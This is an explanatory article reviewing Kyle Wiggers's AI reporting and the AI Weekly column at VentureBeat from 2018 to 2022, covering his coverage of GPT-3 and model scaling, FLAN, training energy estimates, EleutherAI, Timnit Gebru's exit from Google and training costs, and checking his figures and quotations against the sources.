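# Kyle Wiggers's AI reporting and the AI Weekly column at VentureBeat, 2018 to 2022

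## What did Kyle Wiggers write at VentureBeat, and what was AI Weekly?

Kyle Wiggers covered artificial intelligence for VentureBeat, an American technology news site, from 2018 to March 2022. His time there included the rise of large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, answer questions and translate. He left eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made such programs familiar to the general public. Most of his articles were short news stories about companies and research. He also wrote many editions of AI Weekly, VentureBeat's newsletter column on AI, which also appeared as an article on the site. Several staff members wrote the column over the years.

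Before VentureBeat, Wiggers wrote for Digital Trends and for gadget sites including Android Police, Android Authority, Droid-Life and XDA Developers. He also worked at the parenting site Fatherly as an editor responsible for its articles' search rankings. Chris Roush of Talking Biz News, a business journalism site, reported his later moves. Roush (2022), in *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*, gave Wiggers's last title at VentureBeat as senior staff writer and his first day at TechCrunch, a competing technology news site, as March 28, 2022. Wiggers joined TechCrunch as a senior reporter. Roush (2025), in *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*, announced his promotion on March 13, 2025. Wiggers was AI editor for about three months. On June 6, Roush (2025), in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*, wrote that Wiggers would leave the following week for a communications job.

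Wiggers's exact start date at VentureBeat is harder to establish, but by the end of 2018 he was signing editions of AI Weekly as "AI Staff Writer".

### The kinds of article

VentureBeat's stored copies of its older articles often lack a byline, so readers have to identify the author from a signature at the end of the text or from another record. One such record is an archived copy of the home page from January 20, 2021 (VentureBeat, 2021). It lists 40 dated items going back to the night of January 14, and Wiggers wrote 14 of them. Six of his items reported funding rounds, four reported product launches or partnerships, three summarized research, and one was AI Weekly.

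On January 19 alone he published seven stories. Five covered funding rounds totaling $254 million, and all five went up between 4:00 and 5:45 in the morning. That timing fits the common practice of companies giving reporters such news early on condition that nobody publishes before a set hour. The mix was probably typical. Legitimate, a site that advises publicists on when to contact reporters, is a weak source, but eight of the twelve stories of his that it listed from early 2021 also covered funding rounds.

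Funding news left Wiggers the least room to go beyond what companies told him. In VentureBeat's *K Health raises $132 million to launch AI-powered telemedical pediatric service*, from January 19, he described a New York company whose app asks users about 20 questions about their health and symptoms. The app compares the answers with more than 400 million clinical notes and charts, then shows the likelihood of each possible diagnosis as a percentage. Users can pay to have a doctor review the result, and the company was extending the service to children aged 3 to 17. Nearly everything about the product came from K Health or its cofounder Allon Bloch, including the figure of more than 4 million members. Wiggers marked such statements as the company's own with verbs like "claims" and "asserts", and he added a market forecast and a list of competitors. He quoted no outside doctor and gave no figure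 for how often the app's percentages turn out to be right.

Wiggers's articles on product launches followed much the same plan, with a little more commentary. VentureBeat's *Amazon launches Alexa Custom Assistant*, from January 15, is about a service that lets carmakers and device makers build their own voice assistants on the technology behind Amazon's Alexa. Wiggers used an emailed statement from an Amazon spokesperson, a usage survey by NPR and Edison Research, and a forecast that the market for voice recognition in cars would pass $39 billion. He quoted nobody from Fiat Chrysler, the first customer, or from a competitor. Toward the end he gave his own opinion on the business strategy, writing that the service could "cement Alexa's lead" and bring Amazon new revenue if brands took it up. He raised no question about privacy, although the article mentions a car camera that starts recording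 when a driver tells Alexa that the police are pulling the car over.

His summaries of research papers were shorter still. On the same day, in VentureBeat's *Researchers propose using the game Overcooked to benchmark collaborative AI systems*, he reported on a team from Microsoft, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Nottingham. The team used a simplified version of a cooking game to test how well AI systems cope with human partners who behave unexpectedly. The tests included whether a system could get out of the way of a partner carrying an ingredient and whether it could take over a delivery when the partner had stopped moving. No system scored above 65%. The article quotes only the paper and includes no assessment by an independent researcher. Wiggers did, however, pass on the team's warning that its conclusions about particular training techniques were preliminary.

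The cooking game is an example of a benchmark, a fixed test on which researchers score and compare systems. Three other terms recur throughout his reporting on language models. Training data is the material from which a model learns. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Wiggers usually explained these terms in passing, and sometimes loosely. In the AI Weekly edition of January 15, 2021, *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, he defined parameters as "the part of the model that has learned from historical training data", which could leave a newcomer unaware that they are numbers.

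Like anyone who writes at this rate, Wiggers reused material. The January column contains the best known of his stock passages, which are sentences or paragraphs that appear in nearly the same words in several of his articles. This one describes how language models amplify the prejudices in their training data. One sentence in it cites a study "published in April" by researchers at Intel, MIT and a Canadian institute. The study dates from April 2020, and a writer starting afresh in January 2021 would have said "last April" or given the year.

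The other stories from that week have similar traces. In the K Health article, Wiggers wrote that free access for Louisiana residents ran "during the month of April", again without giving the year. In the Alexa article, published two weeks into 2021, he compared the number of tasks people give their voice assistants "this year" with the number in 2019. He may have drafted that article in December and held it for the launch. Either way, words such as "recently" and "this year" don't reliably indicate dates in his work, and a claim that appears in five articles may rest on something he read only once.

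The longer analyses began with a question of his own instead of an announcement. For one in early 2021, he asked several large companies whether and how they were using AI responsibly, and reported their answers. Another, from June 2020, was about GPT-3. These analyses let him compare companies with one another, or a company's claims with published research, and they are a much better guide to his views than the funding news.

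AI Weekly gave Wiggers the most freedom, including the freedom to say "I". *Despite fears of job-stealing robots, AI did a lot of good*, an early edition apparently from December 2018, described Google's work on forecasting floods and earthquake aftershocks. It also quoted Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, who had argued that there had never been a better time to work in the field. "I'm inclined to agree," Wiggers wrote. Both the projects and the favorable assessment in that passage came from Google. By contrast, he built the January 2021 column on an interview with Connor Leahy, a founder of the volunteer research group EleutherAI, and only Leahy says "I" in it.

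### Who wrote AI Weekly

The AI Weekly column began before Wiggers joined VentureBeat. It grew out of the AI Channel, a small reporting team that the site set up in 2016 with Khari Johnson as its first hire, according to *Khari Johnson*, a profile from the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab. In mid-2017 the newsletter went out every Thursday. It opened with a short essay, followed by a digest of VentureBeat's own stories and a few links to other publications.

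Blaise Zerega, then the editor in chief, signed one of those editions. He wrote about Facebook's rules for removing hate speech, which the news organization ProPublica had just reported from leaked documents. He found the rules confusing and contradictory but doubted that any single set could work for two billion users in different countries, whether people or software applied it. "Facebook may be doing a lousy job, but it's a nearly impossible task," he concluded. Readers were asked to send news tips to Johnson and another reporter, Blair Hanley Frank.

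By the end of 2018 Johnson and Wiggers were sharing the column. In his year-end edition, *2018 in machine learning*, Johnson (2018) invited readers to send ideas for coverage to Wiggers or himself. The two were still taking turns more than two years later. In January 2021 Wiggers ended an edition on EleutherAI by asking readers to send tips to Johnson, himself and Seth Colaner, the AI editor. Johnson wrote at least five editions in the first three months of that year, on subjects including the computer chip shortage and office automation.

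One of Johnson's five editions, "Facebook, Google, and the tension between profits and fairness" (March 2021), shows how far apart the writers could be. Johnson started from two events of that week. A group of Google employees had asked Congress and state lawmakers to protect whistleblowers who work on AI ethics, about three months after Google fired Timnit Gebru, a leader of its Ethical AI team. Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* had also published a nine-month investigation of Facebook's responsible AI team. As Johnson summarized it, the team had concentrated on bias in algorithms after complaints from conservative politicians, and had left misinformation and political polarization aside.

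Johnson wrote that Facebook had chosen a definition of fairness that served its business goals, and he held its practices partly responsible for the genocide in Myanmar, the storming of the US Capitol and "digital redlining", meaning online discrimination against particular groups. He thought the incidents at both companies showed a need for regulation. He briefly reported that Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, had called the core of Hao's story incorrect and that Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, had alleged factual errors. Johnson answered that Schroepfer had disputed none of the reported facts and that Hao and her editor had found no mistake when they checked. Much of his evidence came from other newsrooms, including *The Wall Street Journal*, BuzzFeed, Reuters and NBC News, and some came from people who spoke anonymously. VentureBeat mainly added its own interviews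 with legal and policy experts, conducted after Gebru's dismissal. Those experts had concluded that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

Johnson had taken the same position in an October 2020 edition, before the presidential election. He wrote in the first person that he would like to know whether Google's employees had reservations about surveillance at the Mexican border. He ended with "steps we can take to wrangle power away from Big Tech", such as voting and organizing at work.

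Within four years, one column carried an editor's sympathy for Facebook's difficulties, Wiggers's agreement with a Google executive, and Johnson's case for regulating both companies. A reader who attributed all of it to one author would mistake a change of author for a dramatic change of mind. Wiggers may well have agreed with much of what Johnson wrote, but he did not sign it. VentureBeat now also attributes analysis to the journalist who wrote it, and the company itself takes no position on contested political questions, according to the September 2026 version of its *Ethics Statement*. The rules in force in 2021 may have differed.

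Johnson's turn ended that spring. *Wired hires Johnson to cover artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2021) reported on March 30 that he would start at the magazine in April. By October, when the European Parliament's vote on facial recognition was in the news, AI Weekly's request for tips named only Wiggers. The editions from then until March 2022 are therefore the most likely to be his. The request doesn't prove he wrote them, because it listed the reporters who covered AI, and in 2017 it had named two people while a third signed the column.

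## Did he think bigger language models meant progress?

Wiggers mostly didn't think so. In his best-known article on the subject, *OpenAI's massive GPT-3 model is impressive, but size isn't everything*, he treated making models bigger as an expensive way to get higher scores, and one that taught researchers little. He published it on June 1, 2020, a few days after OpenAI released its GPT-3 paper. Mind Matters' *GPT-3 Is “Mindblowing” If You Don’t Question It Too Closely*, which quotes the article, confirms his byline and the date.

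### The GPT-3 article

Wiggers began the VentureBeat article with the model's 175 billion parameters, its memory needs of more than 350 gigabytes and its cost, "an estimated $12 million to train". He didn't say who made the estimate.

Chuan Li of Lambda, which rents out computers for AI work, gave a much lower figure in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*. Li started from the roughly 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations that OpenAI had reported for training. A chip performing 28 trillion operations a second would need 355 years to do them. At $1.50 an hour, a very low cloud price, one training run would cost $4.6 million.

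Li's assumption about speed was close. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues later published OpenAI's own measurement in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Each chip ran at 24.6 trillion operations a second, and training took 10,000 chips 14.8 days. At Li's price, that would cost about $5.3 million. To reach $12 million, OpenAI would have had to pay about $3.40 an hour per chip or spend a lot on trial runs. Either is possible, so Wiggers's figure isn't clearly wrong, but readers had no way to check it.

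He then wrote that startups that couldn't afford such a model needn't worry, because "experts believe" that systems like GPT-3 don't move research forward. In his own words, these systems were "prestige projects that simply demonstrate the scalability of existing techniques". Only one of the three people he quoted went nearly that far.

Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, compared GPT-3 to "some oil-rich country being able to build a very tall skyscraper". He argued that building the skyscraper takes money and engineering, but "there is no scientific advancement per se". He still expected academics and other companies to be happy to use the models.

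Denny Britz, formerly of the Google Brain research team, objected mainly to chasing top benchmark scores. He thought that too many things differ between two systems for a higher score to mean much, and that science should accumulate knowledge. He was less critical of large models themselves. He compared them to particle accelerators, which only some physicists have, and said such work "just adds a different research angle that wouldn't have happened otherwise". Mike Cook, of Queen Mary University of London, wanted research to be cheap and easy to share, but said nobody knew whether the best results would always need large models.

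Wiggers therefore presented one professor's opinion as the view of experts in general. Opinion was divided, as the title of BigDATAwire's *Experts Disagree on the Utility of Large Language Models* (2021) suggests. But others shared Van den Broeck's view. In *GPT-3*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called the model "just a bigger GPT-2", referring to OpenAI's previous model.

Some of the research Wiggers cited fits his argument badly. He mentioned a study in which six of seven neural recommendation systems lost to simpler, older methods, and another that found no evidence of improvement in ten years of work on pruning, which shrinks models by removing parts of them. He offered these as a reminder that inventing new techniques is hard. But he didn't address the possibility that if new techniques so often fail to beat old ones, scaling up an old one starts to look sensible.

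His main technical evidence was a benchmark, adversarial natural language inference (ANLI). A model reads two pieces of text and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or is merely possible. The researchers who built it deliberately collected questions that models get wrong. Guessing scores about 33%, and Wiggers reported that GPT-3 did not do much better.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, says nearly the same in its list of limitations. He left out its comparison with seven smaller versions of the model, which all scored at chance. Only the full-size model, when given some worked examples, rose above chance on the third round of questions, where it closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best existing system. GPT-3's score was weak, but the comparison is evidence that size helped.

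Wiggers also altered a quotation from the same paper. In his version, the team warned that scaling up might run into "the limits of the [technique]". The original words were "the limits of the pretraining objective", meaning the task of predicting text. The change hid what Brown and colleagues thought needed fixing. They thought this objective too crude, partly because it treats every word as equally important. They did expect scaling prediction alone to hit limits, but they proposed adding to it by learning goals from people, by including images, or by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

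### Did a smaller model beat GPT-3?

VentureBeat returned to the subject in September 2021 with *Large language models aren't always more complex*. Wiggers probably wrote it, but the stored copy has no byline to confirm this. The article begins with Maria Antoniak, a language researcher at Cornell University, who considered it an open question whether larger models were the right approach. The main evidence is FLAN, a Google model that outperformed GPT-3 on 19 of 25 tasks, though the writer described it as "far smaller."

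FLAN has 137 billion parameters, 22% fewer than GPT-3. The difference in their training was more important than this difference in size, which was modest in a field where models had been growing tenfold in a year.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues took a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it further on examples phrased as instructions, a method they called instruction tuning. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 kinds of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its examples into plain instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into Chinese. Before testing the model on one kind of task, they removed every dataset of that kind from the extra training, so to do well it had to follow instructions for work it had not practiced.

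The team compared FLAN with the same model before tuning. The two were the same size, but FLAN did better on most datasets. When the team repeated the extra training without the instructions, the gains shrank substantially. These comparisons suggest that the tuning caused the improvement.

The study that VentureBeat used to cast doubt on the value of larger models also showed that its method needed a large model. The researchers tried the method on models of five sizes. It helped at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but at 8 billion and below it made models worse at unfamiliar tasks, possibly because learning the practice tasks used up all their capacity.

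The figure of 19 (20 in a later version of the paper) compares the two models when neither was given worked examples. The article adds that FLAN "even surpassed GPT-3's performance on 10 tasks", which makes little sense after a win on 19. The 10 refers to a harder comparison, in which GPT-3 was given examples and FLAN was not. FLAN won that comparison by a wide margin on some tests, including ANLI, which Wiggers had cited in June 2020 as a sign that adding compute had limits. Fifteen months later, a model of roughly GPT-3's size had done far better on ANLI, after extra training that took less than 2% as many steps as the original training.

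Instruction tuning also had limits. It improved on the untuned model in only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a word refers to. Many of those tests involve finishing a sentence, which the model has already learned to do, so an instruction adds little.

The article has better evidence for its general claim in a study from the Medical University of Vienna, where researchers found that GPT-3 did worse on biomedical text than much smaller models they had carefully tuned for the job. That supports the narrower claim that a small specialized model can beat a large general-purpose one on a well-defined task with good training data.

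### Energy and carbon

The FLAN article ends with the environmental impact of training, and most of the numbers there need correcting or explaining. The writer reported that GPT-3 "used 1,287 megawatts" and FLAN 451, but both figures should be in megawatt-hours. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, and a megawatt-hour is an amount of energy. The computers that trained GPT-3 drew about 3.6 megawatts for two weeks, while a steady 1,287 megawatts would take the full output of a large nuclear reactor.

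The amount itself is sound because it rests on measurements. An earlier estimate in *Carbontracker* (2020) comes to only about 189 megawatt-hours, mainly because it assumed the chips ran at their top advertised speed, when in practice they ran at about a fifth of that.

As an example of how smaller models could help, the article then gives carbon emissions of 552 metric tons for GPT-3 and 26 for FLAN. Training GPT-3 used nearly three times as much energy as training FLAN but caused 21 times the emissions. Most of that gap comes from differences in electricity supply. Patterson and colleagues assumed average American electricity for GPT-3, at 0.429 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while the figures for FLAN imply about 0.06. With average American electricity, FLAN's base model would have caused about 193 tons.

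The writer also repeated an older estimate that "training and searching a certain model" emitted 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, about 284 metric tons. The writer dated it to June 2020, but University of Massachusetts researchers published it in 2019. It concerns a Google project that used software to search for a better model design. The researchers assumed that Google had tested every candidate design at full size, but Google had used a small practice task. Patterson and colleagues, the source of the article's GPT-3 figures, concluded that the real figure was about 3.2 tons, which made the estimate 88 times too high.

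Most of Patterson's coauthors worked at Google and had an interest in a low number, but they also had the measurements. They complained that the press had presented the old figure as if it were for training a single model. VentureBeat avoided that mistake by mentioning the search, but it printed the old estimate next to figures from the study that disputed it, without warning readers.

The broader worry is still valid despite the correction. GPT-3's emissions of 552 tons are almost twice the discredited figure and about equal to those from three round trips of a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Patterson and colleagues added that most companies use more energy running models than training them. The VentureBeat article left out the energy used to run models.

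### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. In the GPT-3 article, Wiggers wrote that Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of AI's most prominent researchers, "argue that AGI is impossible to create". He said this was why they favored other methods, including self-supervised learning, which trains a model on tasks generated from raw data.

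This is partly right about LeCun. At a research conference session with both men that spring, which VentureBeat covered, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because even human intelligence is specialized. He was rejecting the concept, but in the same remarks he spoke of "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful idea, and he has since said that machines can reach it, according to Columbia Engineering. He objected to the term again in December 2025, calling general intelligence "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that he was "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reported.

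Bengio thought the claim was wrong. At the conference, he said he expected machines to eventually acquire all kinds of knowledge about the world. In *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, he said that AI research had made substantial progress but was still far from human level, and that he didn't know how long it would take to get there. He also described the human brain as a machine that people don't yet fully understand.

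Wiggers's contrast between the two camps was also muddled. He set self-supervised learning against OpenAI's reliance on computing power, but GPT-3 learned by predicting text, which is self-supervised learning on a very large scale.

An earlier VentureBeat article, from December 2018, was better because it let the researchers explain their own views. It covered Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, under the headline that AGI was "nowhere close to being a reality". This copy also lacks a byline, though Wiggers covered the subject.

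"There's still much further to go," Hassabis said. DeepMind's game-playing systems needed far more practice than people do, and they couldn't carry knowledge from one field to another. Hinton complained that rewards in reinforcement learning arrive rarely and contain little information, so researchers made up for it with enormous amounts of computation. "I think what [researchers] need is better insights," he said. He suggested having parts of a system set goals for other parts, as a chief executive does for vice presidents. The article also identified a possible step forward in the Transformer, a network design that Google had introduced in 2017 and that GPT-3 uses.

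Hassabis's forecasts have since shortened. Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* that by May 2023 he thought human-level AI might be "just a few years" away. In April 2026 he saw a strong chance of AGI within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck, and in the early summer his forecast was "three to five years", according to the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*.

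None of this makes the 2018 report wrong. If Hassabis is now right, AGI will arrive ten or eleven years after he said there was much further to go. He also runs a company that sells AI, so his forecast isn't neutral evidence. But his doubts in 2018 were about methods, and by 2026 he was talking about a shortage of computing power.

### How the 2020 verdict has aged

A rival view at the time was the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, set out in 2020. It holds that simple networks will keep gaining more general abilities as developers give them more parameters, data and compute, without needing a new idea at each step. If that was right, GPT-3 mattered because it tested the hypothesis at a size nobody had tried.

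The skyscraper comparison fails because a taller building is only more of the same. In the paper Wiggers was reporting on, Brown and colleagues had already shown that the larger model could do things the smaller ones could not. A version with 13 billion parameters could add and subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the full model got every addition and 98.9% of the subtractions right. When people were given short news articles, they could pick out the smallest model's work 76% of the time but the largest model's only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

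The blogger nostalgebraist, a committed skeptic, later withdrew the criticism that the GPT-3 paper was about as uninteresting as such a paper could be, and accepted that knowing what happens at that scale was valuable. But nostalgebraist still found the test results unimpressive and still thought large models were basically like small ones.

By late 2026, language models were writing working software and proving new mathematical theorems. Their developers had combined scale with instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and other methods, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. This counts against Wiggers's claim that models like GPT-3 were prestige projects with little to offer research. Later developers built on those models, and instruction tuning in its original form didn't work without them.

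It supports Brown and colleagues' own, more modest claim that predicting text would not be enough, however large the model. The remedies they listed, including human feedback and reinforcement learning, became standard. Wiggers had their paper and could have reported their prediction.

Britz, one of his experts, was also right that large models would open a line of research without closing the others. Interest in small models grew too, as Cook, another of his experts, would have wished. Scientific American's *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn’t Always Better* describes Microsoft's phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total. The article also notes that bigger models still tended to be more capable.

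## How did he report the power of the big AI labs?

Wiggers reported the labs' power mainly as a problem of access. The best models cost so much to build that a few companies could decide who studied and used them. He put this most strongly in an October 2021 edition of AI Weekly, where he wrote that high training costs favored corporations and world superpowers over smaller players, "cementing incumbent advantages".

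Wiggers had been less worried sixteen months earlier, in VentureBeat's article on GPT-3, largely because of the people he interviewed. Denny Britz said that labs without OpenAI's budget could do other and perhaps more important work, such as studying how a model's size relates to its accuracy. He said "limitations spur creativity" and thought a shortage of money might even help by forcing researchers to understand why a method works. Mike Cook said small labs may be better at judging where research fits into society because they have no company or government to satisfy.

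Britz's example is awkward, since anyone studying the effect of size needs some large models. Black, Biderman and colleagues later argued in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) that a lab without access to a large model can't examine the abilities that appear only at that size.

### The volunteers who wanted to copy GPT-3

Wiggers's January 2021 column on Connor Leahy and EleutherAI dealt with that problem. OpenAI had let anyone download its two earlier GPT models, but it kept GPT-3 on its own computers and sold access through an API, which let customers' programs send text to the model and get text back. It also licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

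Wiggers wrote in VentureBeat that this license "further curtailed access", which could leave readers thinking that only Microsoft could use the model. The license covered the underlying code. Other developers could still use the API, and tens of thousands were doing so by March, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and EleutherAI Foster Open-Source Text Generators* (2021). But they couldn't inspect the training data or the weights, which are the model's trained parameters.

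Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black had founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord, after Leahy half-jokingly proposed copying GPT-3. They started on chips that Google lent to researchers, but concluded that a model of GPT-3's size would take them at least two years. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers, offered its hardware. Neither side would pay the other, and CoreWeave would get an open model for its customers. The group hoped to finish as early as August.

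Even a challenge to the big labs needed a company's backing, and for a time it came from Google, one of those labs. The newsletter Import AI (2021) valued Google's help at hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing a month. It also noted the contradiction that Google's own ethics researchers were publishing warnings about such models.

The volunteers also assembled their own training data, the Pile, from 22 smaller collections, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, Wikipedia, program code, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Wiggers gave its size as 835 gigabytes. Black and colleagues gave it as 825 gibibytes, or about 886 gigabytes.

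### Leahy's arguments for release

Wiggers raised three objections to the plan: language models repeat the prejudices in their data, extremists could use them for propaganda, and training them emits carbon. He took all three from published work and put them to Leahy. He quoted no critic of EleutherAI, and nobody in the column responds to Leahy's answers, though some needed a response.

On misuse, Leahy argued that a propagandist would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm, a group of people paid to post online. He also said that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything. The second claim weakens the first, because if machine-written text keeps getting cheaper, it will eventually cost less than a troll farm.

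EleutherAI argued the case more carefully in a later blog post. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and noted that many well-funded groups were already building such models. That may be true of governments and large companies, but the argument leaves out dangerous actors with little money, to whom a free download matters most.

Leahy was more convincing about research. He said companies would put these models into products, and academics could study the resulting problems only if they had the models. EleutherAI's experience supports this. When Black and colleagues compared their model with GPT-3, they could afford to run GPT-3 only on tests without worked examples. They also had to rely on estimates of the sizes of the models OpenAI was selling, because OpenAI hadn't confirmed them. They listed several studies that had depended on earlier public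 models, including work on how much of its training text a model memorizes.

Leahy called the energy objection a "red herring" and said that training such a model takes much less energy than a single transatlantic flight to present a paper about AI's emissions. Wiggers printed this claim without checking, and it was wrong for GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues put one passenger's round trip between San Francisco and New York at 1.2 tons of carbon dioxide, so GPT-3's 552 tons equal about 460 such trips. Training even the much smaller model that EleutherAI eventually produced emitted about 32 tons, or 35 round trips by Black and colleagues' own estimate.

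Clean electricity narrows the gap a great deal. *BLOOM* (2022) describes an open model of GPT-3's size whose training electricity caused only 25 tons of emissions. That is still far more than one passenger's share of a flight, but well below the 180 tons for the whole jet. Leahy's other comparison, with the physics laboratory CERN, is stronger. He said nobody complains about CERN's energy bill, because people think the results are worth it.

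### What EleutherAI released, and what Leahy said later

EleutherAI never produced a copy of GPT-3. In 2021 it released GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was trained on 96 of CoreWeave's chips and has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Stella Biderman, one of the group's leaders, later told the US Senate that each of the three had been the largest open-source language model at its release.

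Larger organizations built models of GPT-3's size sooner. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* counted about half a dozen models announced in 2021 that were at least as big as GPT-3. This supports Leahy's prediction that the technology would spread regardless. It also supports Wiggers's concern, because the technology spread mostly among rich institutions, and Black and colleagues complained that almost all the large models remained proprietary.

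Wiggers mentioned that Leahy had earlier tried to copy GPT-2, but left out that Leahy had decided against releasing the copy after AI safety researchers persuaded him that it would set a bad precedent. A reader who knew this would have wanted to know why Leahy later changed his mind.

His emphasis soon shifted again. In a 2022 interview, the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, he still wanted more researchers to have access to AI, and he urged young people to go into safety research. That year he cofounded Conjecture, an AI safety company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Wanting open access to existing models is compatible with wanting a halt to larger ones, but by 2023 he had changed his mind about whether anything could be done to stop models growing. In January 2021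 he had told Wiggers that they would inevitably keep growing as long as growth brought benefits, and that "there isn't really anything that can be done about it".

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Six weeks before the EleutherAI column, AI Weekly covered another form of control, a company's power over what its researchers publish. Timnit Gebru announced on December 2, 2020, that Google had forced her out. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described the disputed paper, which was about the risks of large language models.

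VentureBeat's column was headlined *In firing Timnit Gebru, Google puts commercial interests ahead of ethics*. The stored copy is unsigned, but its passage on biased language models reappears almost word for word in the EleutherAI column, which Wiggers signed. He had a draft of the disputed paper and argued that it "simply spotlighted well-understood problems". He noted that Google used large language models in products such as its translation service, and so had a commercial interest in the subject. He concluded that the episode was a bad sign for the company's willingness to debate such issues openly.

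Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, gave a different account in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. According to Dean, Gebru's team shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted in the review, and Dean wrote that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

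Gebru wrote in an email to colleagues, which Platformer also printed, that at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, a manager ordered her to retract the paper. She wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before writing the paper. When she asked for the objections, she learned that her manager could only read them to her from a confidential document.

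Wiggers's column covers only one part of this, Dean's complaint about missing research. It omits the review deadline and the claim that Gebru had resigned. VentureBeat had reported Dean's version of her exit in a separate news story, but anyone who read only the column got a one-sided account.

His reply to Dean was also weak. He called the efficiency argument "disingenuous" because Google had trained its GShard model on 2,048 of its chips, at roughly 200 watts each, which suggested "an enormous amount of power". He didn't say how long the chips ran, which is needed to calculate the energy used. Patterson and colleagues later reported that the training took 3.1 days and 24 megawatt-hours, less than a fiftieth of what GPT-3 needed. GShard activates only a small part of itself for each word, so it was a good example of the efficiency Dean meant. Dean coauthored that study, which appeared months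 after the dispute, so neither Gebru nor Wiggers could have used it.

Later reporting gives some support to his suspicion about motives, because it suggests the objections were to the paper's message as well as its citations. According to Wired, which relied on Gebru's memory and notes, the confidential document included a complaint that the paper painted too bleak a picture of the technology.

### The cost of Megatron-Turing

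The October 2021 column began with Megatron-Turing, a language model from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. It had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as the largest existing model of its type, according to Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. Wiggers reported that training used 4,480 chips across 560 servers. He wrote that "experts" put the cost in the millions of dollars, again without naming any.

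He gave a more precise figure for a 10-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained on 512 chips for ten days, and he calculated the cost as "over $300,000" at $2.28 an hour per chip, but the correct total is about $280,000. More importantly, the example undercuts his point, because it shows that a parameter count can be a very poor guide to cost. Alibaba's model had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but GPT-3 had needed about 29 times as much time on the same type of chip.

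Wiggers's better evidence was that even rich labs couldn't afford to experiment freely. In VentureBeat he wrote that cost had kept OpenAI from retraining GPT-3 to fix a mistake, and DeepMind from running some design tests for its StarCraft system. EleutherAI soon had the same experience when Black and colleagues noticed a coding mistake in GPT-NeoX-20B after training was too far along to restart, though later tests suggested that it did no harm.

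### What the efficiency passage leaves out

In the same column, Wiggers reused a passage from his GPT-3 article and his EleutherAI column. The passage cites an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months since 2012. He had introduced the finding in the two earlier pieces as evidence that efficiency "might offset the mounting compute requirements", but in October he called it "a sliver of good news".

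The finding comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Their work was mostly an experiment, though Wiggers called it a survey. They retrained well-known image-recognition systems and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the system that had set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had.

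So a small lab could repeat an old result with far less compute, but that didn't mean it could keep up with the leaders. Between 2012 and 2018, efficiency on this task rose 25-fold, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two, because a lab with more compute also gets more out of each unit. They estimated that the largest projects had 7.5 million times as much effective compute in 2018 as in 2012, though they called the estimate speculative. A lab whose budget stayed the same would have gained only 25-fold. Wiggers reported the paper's rate correctly, but he was wrong to use "offset" about the gap between large and small labs.

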